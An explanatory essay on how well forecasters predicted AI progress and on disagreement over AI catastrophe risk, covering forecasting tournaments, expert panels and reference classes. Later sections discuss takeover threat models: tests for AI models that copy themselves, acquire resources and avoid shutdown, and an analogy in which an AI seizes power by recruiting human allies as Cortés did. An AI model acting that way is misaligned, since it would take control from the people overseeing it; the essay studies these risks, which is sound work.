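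A well-chosen reference class might have helped. MATH was new and few people had tried to build models for it, so the obvious class was other benchmarks soon after their release. On Lambada, an earlier test in which a model supplies a missing word, the best score rose from 7.3 to 49 percent within a year of the paper that introduced it. A forecaster who knew of several such cases would have given a jump a much higher probability.

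### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was larger. It ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, some of them superforecasters and some experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament, and its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, covers the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Four of them were about AI's performance on tests, and the table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes.

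| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Anyone who gave the Olympiad result 2.3 percent has a Brier score of 0.95 on that question, close to the worst possible. The experts' 8.6 percent scores 0.84, which is hardly better. Still, these four results are weaker evidence against the forecasters than four independent misses would be, because the same general improvement in language models produced all of them, and anyone who underestimated it would have been wrong on all four.

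Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Individually, though, they were less accurate than two very simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule but did not beat the trend rule.

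This result is embarrassing for the forecasters, but it is weaker evidence about AI than it seems. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. But predicting no change would have worked terribly for MATH scores.

### Forecasting one year ahead

Forecasters did much better in a survey about 2025. AI Digest, a website about AI trends, collected forecasts from 421 people around the start of that year, and Epoch AI analysed them after it ended.

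| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
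| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters' median predictions were almost exactly right for two of the benchmarks and badly off only for Cybench. They expected FrontierMath scores to rise by 16 percentage points in a year, and the scores rose by 17.

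These forecasters were unusual. Most had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or social media, nearly three quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Their accuracy does not seem to come simply from expecting fast progress, because those who expected such machines later than 2030 predicted the benchmark results about as well as those who expected them sooner, and if anything slightly better.

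People who follow AI closely can predict its test scores quite well a year ahead. The survey can't show whether they succeeded because they knew the field or because the horizon was short. XPT participants had forecast up to three years ahead, with much less data on how language models improve.

### The expert panel

LEAP, the panel that also ranked AI against earlier technologies, should eventually provide the best evidence. Its members answer five or six questions a month, and the Forecasting Research Institute plans to continue for at least three years (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The first three surveys drew 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The institute specifies in advance how it will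 decide the answer to each question, and it awards prizes to accurate forecasters. Staff of the leading AI companies were less willing than others to take part, but weighting the answers to correct for this barely changed the results.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and is a member of the panel, compared its forecasts with what happened. The table combines some of his figures with the Forecasting Research Institute's.

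| Question | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | Experts: 75% by end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test | Experts: 14% by end of 2026, 33% by end of 2030 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Longest software task that AI completes with 80% success | Experts: 3.4 hours by end of 2026; superforecasters: 3.5 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
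| Share of American work assisted by generative AI | About 4% at end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The programming forecast failed almost at once. The survey closed on 20 December 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then reached 33 percent, a score the median expert had not expected for another five years. A reader of that post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so 33 percent means five of them. The four best earlier models had solved one each, but together they had solved three different problems. AI as a whole had therefore improved less than the jump in the top score suggests.

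The forecast of task length has held up much better, although it was easier to make. The survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and told respondents that the record was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that a new model doubled that record three days before the survey closed, which was nearly all the progress the experts had expected for the rest of the year.

Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, experts had done somewhat better, and AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He suggests that what these leaders predicted would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months. His own forecasts were higher than most of the panel's, but two of the five he could check were still much too low.

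However, scoring a panel this early favours his conclusion. A forecast for 2030 can be shown to be too low as soon as a model passes it, but it cannot be shown to be too high until 2030. The first errors to appear will therefore nearly all be underestimates, even if the panel turns out to have made as many overestimates. Forecasts for dates that have already passed, such as the XPT's benchmark questions and the AI Digest survey, do not have this problem, and their large misses on AI's abilities were also underestimates.

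### The Millennium Prize question

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution to each of seven unsolved problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. That summer LEAP asked for the probability that AI would solve or substantially help solve another. The median expert answered 10 percent by the end of 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040, and superforecasters gave almost the same figure for 2030. For 2030, a quarter of the experts said 10 percent or less and another quarter said 50 percent or more.

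Many of those with low forecasts used a base rate. They pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. If solutions arrive at random at a constant rate of one every 25 years, the expected number in the roughly 5.5 years between the survey and the end of 2030 is 5.5/25, or 0.22. The chance of at least one is then 1 − e^(−0.22), or about 20 percent.

This happens to match the experts' median, but other ways of counting are just as reasonable. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, noted that the problems are much older than the prize. Mathematicians have worked on them for about a century on average, which makes one solution in roughly 700 problem-years. With six problems left, that rate gives a chance of about 5 percent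 by 2030. Both figures are for a solution by anyone, so on this reasoning the chance of a solution involving AI is lower.

The more basic weakness is that the class contains only one success. If the true rate is constant, one solution in 25 years gives a 95 percent confidence interval from about one solution every thousand years to one every four or five years. The chance of a solution by 2030 could therefore be anywhere from less than 1 percent to about 70 percent. The estimate is nearly as uncertain as one drawn from a single precedent, even though counting six unsolved problems makes the method look like it uses a broad reference class.

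The base rate also describes human mathematicians. It can be a good guide to how often they will solve such problems but still provide very little information about a machine that can get help from thousands of copies of itself.

#### The two-year rule

Some forecasts were low because of the Clay Mathematics Institute's waiting period, not because of how soon forecasters expected AI to find a proof. The institute considers a problem solved only after the proposed solution has appeared in a suitable publication, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it. For the Poincaré conjecture, the award came more than seven years after the first publication. LEAP's question depends on credible reports from the institute that someone has found a solution, so many forecasters assumed that the two-year wait applied.

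On that reading, a "yes" for 2027 requires a solution published by the end of 2025, only months after the survey. Mayland put the chance at 2 percent for 2027, 40 percent for 2030 (twice the median) and 80 percent for 2040. If a solution has to appear by the end of 2028 to count for 2030, the rate of one every 25 years gives about 13 percent instead of 20.

AI then solved two of the problems within three months. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had settled the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The agents showed that the equations can "blow up", meaning that a quantity such as the fluid's speed becomes infinite. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that a computer has checked the proof in the programming language Lean. AI also proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns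 the distribution of prime numbers. The mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that proof on 20 November, according to the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026).

According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI set its model to work on all six problems on 1 September, after hearing rumours that others had solved two of them. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown. The Navier–Stokes work used up to 10,000 agents and took about 88 hours.

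The institute will not validate that solution for at least two years, according to Europa Press' *Instituto Clay valorará si la solución al problema de Navier-Stokes depende* (2026). LEAP may therefore have to record "no" for 2027. If it does, the median expert's 10 percent will get a Brier score of 0.01, close to the perfect score of 0, and Todd's 7 percent, which he calls "woefully off", will score even better. If the answer for 2030 is "yes", the median expert's 20 percent will score 0.64 and Mayland's 40 percent will score 0.36. With those two outcomes, a forecaster who was sure that AI could never solve such a problem would get a perfect score for 2027 and the worst possible score, 1, for 2030.

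#### How much of the error was about AI?

The two-year rule explains most of the low forecasts for 2027 and some of the gap for 2030. It can't explain the forecasts for 2040, when a two-year delay would make little difference. The median expert gave a 40 percent chance that AI would not even have substantially helped with a solution by then.

In another survey with a similar result, from December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium problems. Todd reports that their median estimate was about 2054. A wait of two years, or even seven, accounts for only a small part of a 28-year error.

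Forecasters with low estimates also gave reasons unrelated to base rates. Murphy and colleagues quote a mathematician who wrote that current AI could apply known techniques but seemed unable to do creative work of this kind. Others argued that language models only recombine patterns and that a solution would need a new type of system. These inside-view arguments led to the same mistake as the base rate.

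Those with high forecasts tended to cite a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In January 2025 he said his company was close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year and a half. Mayland said the biggest factor in his own forecast was how seriously to take Hassabis. A different company's system found a solution 20 months after his remark. Trusting one well-placed person worked better here than counting solved problems, but it can't be relied on every time, because a chief executive has obvious reasons to make his company sound close to success.

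### Why were the forecasts too low?

None of these projects told some forecasters to use a reference class and others to study AI itself, so the evidence about causes comes from forecasters' written reasons and from comparisons between questions.

Using a reference class that was too broad, or that contained only human efforts, clearly lowered some of the Millennium forecasts. This is a less convincing explanation for the low benchmark forecasts. Other technologies have no long history of taking MATH or MMLU, and the closest available class, other benchmarks soon after their release, would have raised the forecasts.

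Discounting AI's own trend seems to have mattered more. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between that rate and the earlier one. Progress stayed at the faster rate. His compromise resembles partial pooling, which moves an unusual recent result towards a longer average. This is sensible when the recent change may be luck, but it makes forecasts too low when the speed-up is real. Epoch AI found a simpler mistake in the reasons people gave for low Cybench forecasts. Several people just wrote that the test was hard and didn't extrapolate the trend at all.

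Many people extrapolated the past trend in revenue and still forecast too little growth. They assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold, from $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion. The survey had also given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Using the correct figure would have removed less than a third of the median forecaster's error, since even tripling it gives only $19.2 billion.

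An out-of-date figure probably also affected forecasts on the question about work. LEAP told its members that generative AI had recently assisted with about 2 percent of working hours. In a later version of the same research, the estimate for November 2024 was 1.6 to 6.6 percent, with a midpoint of 4.1. Someone who was told 2 percent and predicted 4 percent for the end of 2025 expected use to double. The actual figure was 5.7 percent, less than one and a half times the revised midpoint. The forecasting error may therefore have come mostly from a poor measurement of existing use, rather than from a failure to foresee rapid adoption.

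#### Reading a benchmark curve

Percentages are a misleading scale for extrapolation, because a score can't go above 100. Progress on a benchmark often follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, fast in the middle and slow again near the top. One way to straighten the curve is to convert each score *p* into odds:

odds = p/(1 − p)

If the odds double at regular intervals, a score that starts at 2 percent goes to about 4, 8, 14, 25, 40, 57, 72, 84 and 91 percent. Extending a straight line through the first two scores gives about 20 percent at the end. Todd says he made roughly this mistake. He had not appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 percent can represent as much progress as one from 10 to 20.

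A forecaster who uses the right curve still has to choose where the trend starts. On FrontierMath, for example, the best score was 2 percent in late 2024, 24 percent after OpenAI announced its model o3 that December, and 40.7 percent at the end of 2025. A prediction for September 2026 based on these figures depends on which starting point the forecaster chooses.

| Start of the trend | Times the odds doubled by end of 2025 | Forecast for September 2026 |
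|---|---|---|
| 2%, just before o3 | 5.1 | Almost 90% |
| 24%, just after o3 | 1.1 | About 55% |

The actual score was 94 percent. The starting points are only weeks apart, but only one includes the jump from o3. Choosing that one because it gave a better answer would be hindsight. In late 2025 a careful forecaster could have argued that o3 was a one-time gain from a new method and that the slower progress since then was the better guide.

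Extrapolating a trend requires judgments much like those involved in choosing a reference class. The forecaster must decide which measurements to include, how far back to go and what shape of curve to fit. Unlike a reference class, however, a trend uses measurements of AI itself, and the forecaster can check these decisions against new measurements every few months.

### Where forecasters expected too much

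Forecasters don't underestimate every technology. XPT participants were much too optimistic on two questions about technologies for fighting climate change, one on the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity and the other on how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air.

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters | Experts | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
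| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Here the superforecasters came closer than the experts because they expected less change. Expecting less change also made them less accurate on AI benchmarks, which partly explains why *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups equally accurate overall. To apply a general scepticism about new technology to hydrogen but not to AI, forecasters need some way to tell the two apart in advance. One difference is that hydrogen plants and capture machines take years to build, whereas a developer can test a new model on a benchmark in a day.

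Forecasts about driverless taxis differ for the same reason. In late 2024, driverless taxis provided about 0.27 percent of ride-hailing trips in the United States. Mayland assumed that this share would double every year, reaching 2.2 percent in 2027 and 17.3 percent in 2030. The median expert predicted 7.3 percent for 2027, which requires the share to triple every year until then, and 20 percent for 2030. Mayland guessed that the experts had paid too little attention to regulation and to the work of expanding from city to city. Nobody can score these forecasts until the end of 2027, but they are a fair test of whether people who know AI well expect its physical uses to spread too fast.

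#### The pace of *AI 2027*

The best-known forecast to overestimate the pace of AI progress is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over programming and then AI research, and become far more capable than humans during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, checked its first predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and estimated that measurable progress had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that rate, changes that take a year in the scenario would take about 18 months. In July 2026, with more data, they raised the estimate to about 75 percent. Todd puts it at 70 to 90 percent.

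The scenario's errors went in both directions. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 85 percent by mid-2025, when the actual best was 74.5 percent, and OpenAI's value reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. But it underestimated revenue. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, against a predicted $18 billion, and Anthropic's was around $65 billion by September 2026, when the scenario predicted $38 billion for the largest AI company.

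Authors who grade their own work have some choice of method. In the February assessment, Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories of prediction first, which gave about 65 percent. Averaging all the predictions directly would have given 75 percent, so in this case they chose the less flattering method and said so.

The same measure can be applied roughly to the LEAP experts. They expected the FrontierMath score to take more than five years to reach 75 percent, but it took little more than one, so progress was over four times as fast as they predicted. Comparing this figure with the scenario's exaggerates the difference, because it comes from one of the experts' worst forecasts, while the scenario's is an average over many. Even so, the scenario, which many people dismissed as science fiction, was closer on the speed of AI progress than most of the panel's benchmark forecasts.

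The scenario was less successful outside technology. It had China bringing its AI companies and computing power under central control by mid-2026, but Nardo (2026) points out in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the companies still compete independently. Nardo finds the same pattern in Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021). Kokotajlo correctly predicted that text predictors would become chatbots and then agents that write notes to themselves. But he also predicted a great surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided into separate ideological networks, neither of which happened as he described. A graph of benchmark scores could help predict AI capabilities but not these social effects.

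AI has had little effect on the whole economy so far, as most forecasters expected. Todd, who thinks nearly everyone underestimated AI, agrees that it has not yet had a large effect on GDP or employment. This is compatible with the surprising growth in revenue, because OpenAI and Anthropic's combined $100 billion a year, some of it from customers abroad, is only about a third of one percent of an American economy of roughly $30 trillion. That revenue could quadruple without necessarily being noticeable in the national accounts. The first four years are therefore consistent with both the forecast that AI will follow electrification and the forecast based on a count of 200 technologies.

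## Comparison classes and disagreement about AI catastrophe

Forecasters will eventually find out how AI affects the economy. They will have a much harder time learning from experience whether AI will destroy humanity, because nothing like that has happened before and no one would survive to check the forecasts if it did.

Participants in the XPT, the 2022 tournament in which forecasters underestimated AI's benchmark scores, also estimated the risk of disasters by 2100. The table shows median forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and, for AI, from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. A catastrophe means at least a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The experts in the last two rows are AI specialists.

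| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

Participants could earn money by persuading each other, but few changed their minds.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people, using *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven were sceptics from the XPT, including nine superforecasters, and all eleven had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 percent. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The organisers expected this second group to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10 percent. They began looking for its members by asking staff at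 Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. Participants debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, and both had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

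The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Little of even that small convergence was due to the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously. By the end, each group could state the other's best arguments much as the other group would have, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they still disagreed.

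Moving someone from 0.12 percent to 20 percent would still require new evidence that is about 200 times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't.

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 questions about events by 2030 that might change people's minds. The best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael.

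| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of existential catastrophe, before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| If testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% |

Finding the abilities would push Yael and Blake further apart. Overall, they would expect the answer to remove about 5 percent of their disagreement, but only because both think the finding is unlikely and Yael would worry less if the abilities weren't found. The median sceptic would react to the finding more strongly than Blake, going from 0.1 to 1 percent, but gave it only a 1 percent chance.

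The project's 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how common either view is. It did show that two months of serious effort wasn't enough to resolve the disagreement, and it produced a good record of why.

### Which claim is extraordinary?

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but each thought the burden of proof lay with the other. The sceptics thought it extraordinary to claim that a species which has survived for hundreds of thousands of years will be wiped out this century. The concerned group thought it extraordinary to claim that people will go on living safely alongside something much more intelligent than they are.

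The same difference affected how the two groups calculated risk. Sceptics tended to list the things that would all have to go wrong. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there are five, each with a 25 percent chance given that the earlier ones have happened. The risk is then 0.25⁵, or about 0.1 percent. Concerned participants tended to list the things that would all have to go right. If there are five of those, each with a 95 percent chance, humanity's chance of survival is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent, and the risk is about 23 percent. These results are close to the two groups' actual forecasts, and the assumptions behind both sound reasonable.

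In one recorded call, a concerned participant with the pseudonym Wesley tried to find out how dangerous something would have to be before Blake stopped forecasting from humanity's long record of survival. Wesley gave the example of aliens landing who were far more intelligent than people and wanted an atmosphere that people can't breathe. Blake didn't rule out that AI could become that capable, doubted that present safeguards were enough, and didn't know whether anyone would invent better ones in time. Wesley could not see how this fitted with a risk of about one in a thousand.

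The moderator suggested that Blake was reserving most of the probability for developments nobody had thought of. Wesley reasonably asked why people should end up fine in 99 percent of those cases, and Blake had no specific answer. But Wesley's position also needs a default assumption about unforeseen developments, since they could just as well remove a danger as create one.

The sceptics did think AI could cause harm. Participants also forecast a broader set of bad outcomes in which AI causes extinction, halves the population, or leaves people rating their lives below 4 out of 10 on average.

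| When one of these outcomes first happens | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

(These are medians for each row, so the columns needn't add up to 100.) Both groups also thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic not until 2450. Much of the dispute about this century is therefore about speed, and the sceptics' belief that the world changes slowly explains a large part of it.

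### What each class leaves out

The longest record sceptics can cite is the survival of *Homo sapiens* for roughly 3,000 centuries. Laplace's rule of succession, which Davidson used as a starting point for forecasting AGI, gives a 1/3,002 chance of extinction in the next century, or about 0.03 percent. A reference class like this can support a forecast as low as 0.12 percent, but none of those centuries contained machines that could outthink people.

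Technologies that people feared and survived are a closer match, but there are far fewer of them. If there have been 20 (again an invented number), the rule gives 1/22, or 4.5 percent, for the next one. Counting alone would give 0.12 percent only if there had been more than 800 such technologies. The sceptics' forecasts therefore depend heavily on arguments about AI itself, such as how hard it would be to kill people in every remote settlement.

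Humanity's survival of past technologies is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody can look back on a technology that killed everyone. The same observation selection effect complicates arguments from human evolution. Near misses are more informative. One concerned participant asked whether the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis had really been as low as 0.1 percent.

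A related class is failed predictions of doom. Blake's example was Y2K, the fear that computers would fail when the year changed from 1999 to 2000. Programmers had spent years repairing the affected software, so the lack of widespread failures doesn't show that the warnings were wrong. Y2K better fits another of the sceptics' arguments, that people respond to a danger once they see it, though this danger was unusually easy to see because its date was known in advance.

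The concerned group started from what happens when a more intelligent species arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans got there. This class contains many extinctions, but the newcomers were humans every time, so these cases can't show how much the behaviour of more capable newcomers varies.

It's also easy to overlook the species that survived humans. Blake pointed out that nobody has tried to hunt down every last cockroach. Wesley had compared people's position under advanced AI to that of chimpanzees, dolphins or ants, all of which still exist. One concerned participant lowered their forecast after learning more about how often other species had died out once humans arose. The usual reply is that humans rarely set out to exterminate other species. They drove some extinct while pursuing food and land,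 and an AI system could likewise destroy people while using the Earth's resources for something else. This is plausible, but most species that humans overpowered lost control of their surroundings without dying out, so this reference class is much stronger evidence that people will lose power than that they will all die.

Mammoths did not build humans, choose how to train them or test them before release. People can do all of this with AI, and the displaced species provide no evidence about how much it helps. People did build and test the feared technologies, but no bomb or reactor has ever pursued a goal of its own or resisted being switched off. Combining the two classes wouldn't supply the evidence missing from either. This is another case of reference class tennis, in which the participants had eight weeks to explain their choices.

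### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

More capable newcomers have also overpowered human societies. In a post for AI Impacts, Kokotajlo studied three cases from the early sixteenth century to see how large an advantage a small group needs to do this.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and within about two years conquered the Aztec empire, which had several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered the much larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took its emperor hostage. By 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers and sometimes against opponents who had more cannons.

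Kokotajlo argued that these men had somewhat better weapons and ships, and more experience of such conquests, but nothing like godlike powers. They knew little about the places they invaded, and they fought each other. An AI system might likewise take over without miraculous technology, by advising some people and helping them defeat others. He stressed that he was no historian and that three cases don't prove anything about AI.

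The most common objection is that disease helped the conquerors. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, from a history textbook, describes smallpox killing thousands in the Aztec capital and credits it as much as military strength for the city's fall. Kokotajlo replied in the comments that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had taken their emperor captive, and that it struck his local allies too. The objection is stronger for Peru, where the epidemic came before Pizarro and helped start the civil war that he exploited. It doesn't apply to Afonso, but he is the weakest precedent for a takeover, because he wanted ports rather than the empires behind them and had better ships in a contest over sea trade.

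Cortés's small force relied on local allies. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, many from peoples who resented Aztec rule. The conquest was closer to a rebellion that foreigners helped to organise and then took over, since the Spanish later broke their treaties and ruled their allies as well. Kokotajlo reasonably counts this in favour of his argument, because an AI system could also recruit people who want to defeat their rivals. But it means that the size of the newcomer's own force matters less as a warning sign than whether the society is divided and whether anyone can stop the newcomer once the fighting is over.

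Kokotajlo denied picking only successes. After thinking of Cortés and Pizarro, he predicted a third such conqueror in the same period, looked for one, and found Afonso. But a search for conquerors would miss failed expeditions. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the Spanish governor had sent to arrest Cortés, later led about 300 men inland from the Florida coast, and only four survived.

The three cases refute the general claim that nobody can take over a society without first having more power than everyone in it, but they don't show how often such attempts succeed. They also leave out a defence that the Aztecs didn't have against Cortés, since an AI would run on computers that people own.

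### Does accuracy show whom to trust?

The Forecasting Research Institute compared XPT participants' accuracy on 38 resolved short-run questions with their forecasts of long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants was not consistently more or less worried than the rest, so following the most accurate forecasters would not settle the disagreement.

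Both sides have argued from their forecasting records, but neither record shows much about whose estimate of the risk is better. Superforecasters earned their name on questions that mostly closed within two years, and their success there doesn't show that 0.38 percent is a better estimate than 3 percent. The experts were less wrong about AI benchmarks, but this is weak evidence for their estimate, because someone can forecast AI's abilities correctly and still misjudge whether those abilities are dangerous. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to suppose that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2070, ten said this would raise their estimate of the risk, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Fast progress should still move the sceptics somewhat, because it weakens their argument that dangerous AI is a long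 way off.

Other evidence from the XPT seems to favour the sceptics. Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) add that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried others were. They see this as a sign that people look for confirming evidence when feedback is unlikely to embarrass them. That may be right, but people who assume others share their view will predict others' forecasts well whenever that view is common, whether or not it is true. And someone who expects a danger to arrive in 2045 has no reason to make extreme forecasts for 2024.

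Who took part also matters. According to comments on the institute's announcement, 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in that movement. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. According to another comment, Samotsvety, a forecasting group with an excellent record, puts the risk from AI higher than the average superforecaster does.

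The estimates may depend heavily on how the question is worded. When the institute asked members of the public to give the probability of extinction as "1 in X" instead of as a percentage, their estimates fell by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute thought the wording would affect experts and superforecasters less, but nobody had tested how much less.

Averaging the two camps' estimates doesn't avoid the choice either. The ordinary average of 20 and 0.12 percent is about 10 percent. Taking the geometric mean of the odds, another common method, gives 1.7 percent.

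More XPT questions will close in 2030, but few of them can test the risk forecasts directly. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* puts the superforecasters' estimate of an AI catastrophe by then at 0.01 percent, so neither they nor most of the concerned group would be surprised if none had happened. Other questions should be more useful, such as whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. It makes more sense to trust people on specific subjects where they have a record, such as the speed of AI progress or the reactions of governments, than to adopt their estimate of the risk as a whole. Nobody yet has a record on how likely a very capable system is to turn against people, or on whether anyone could then stop it.
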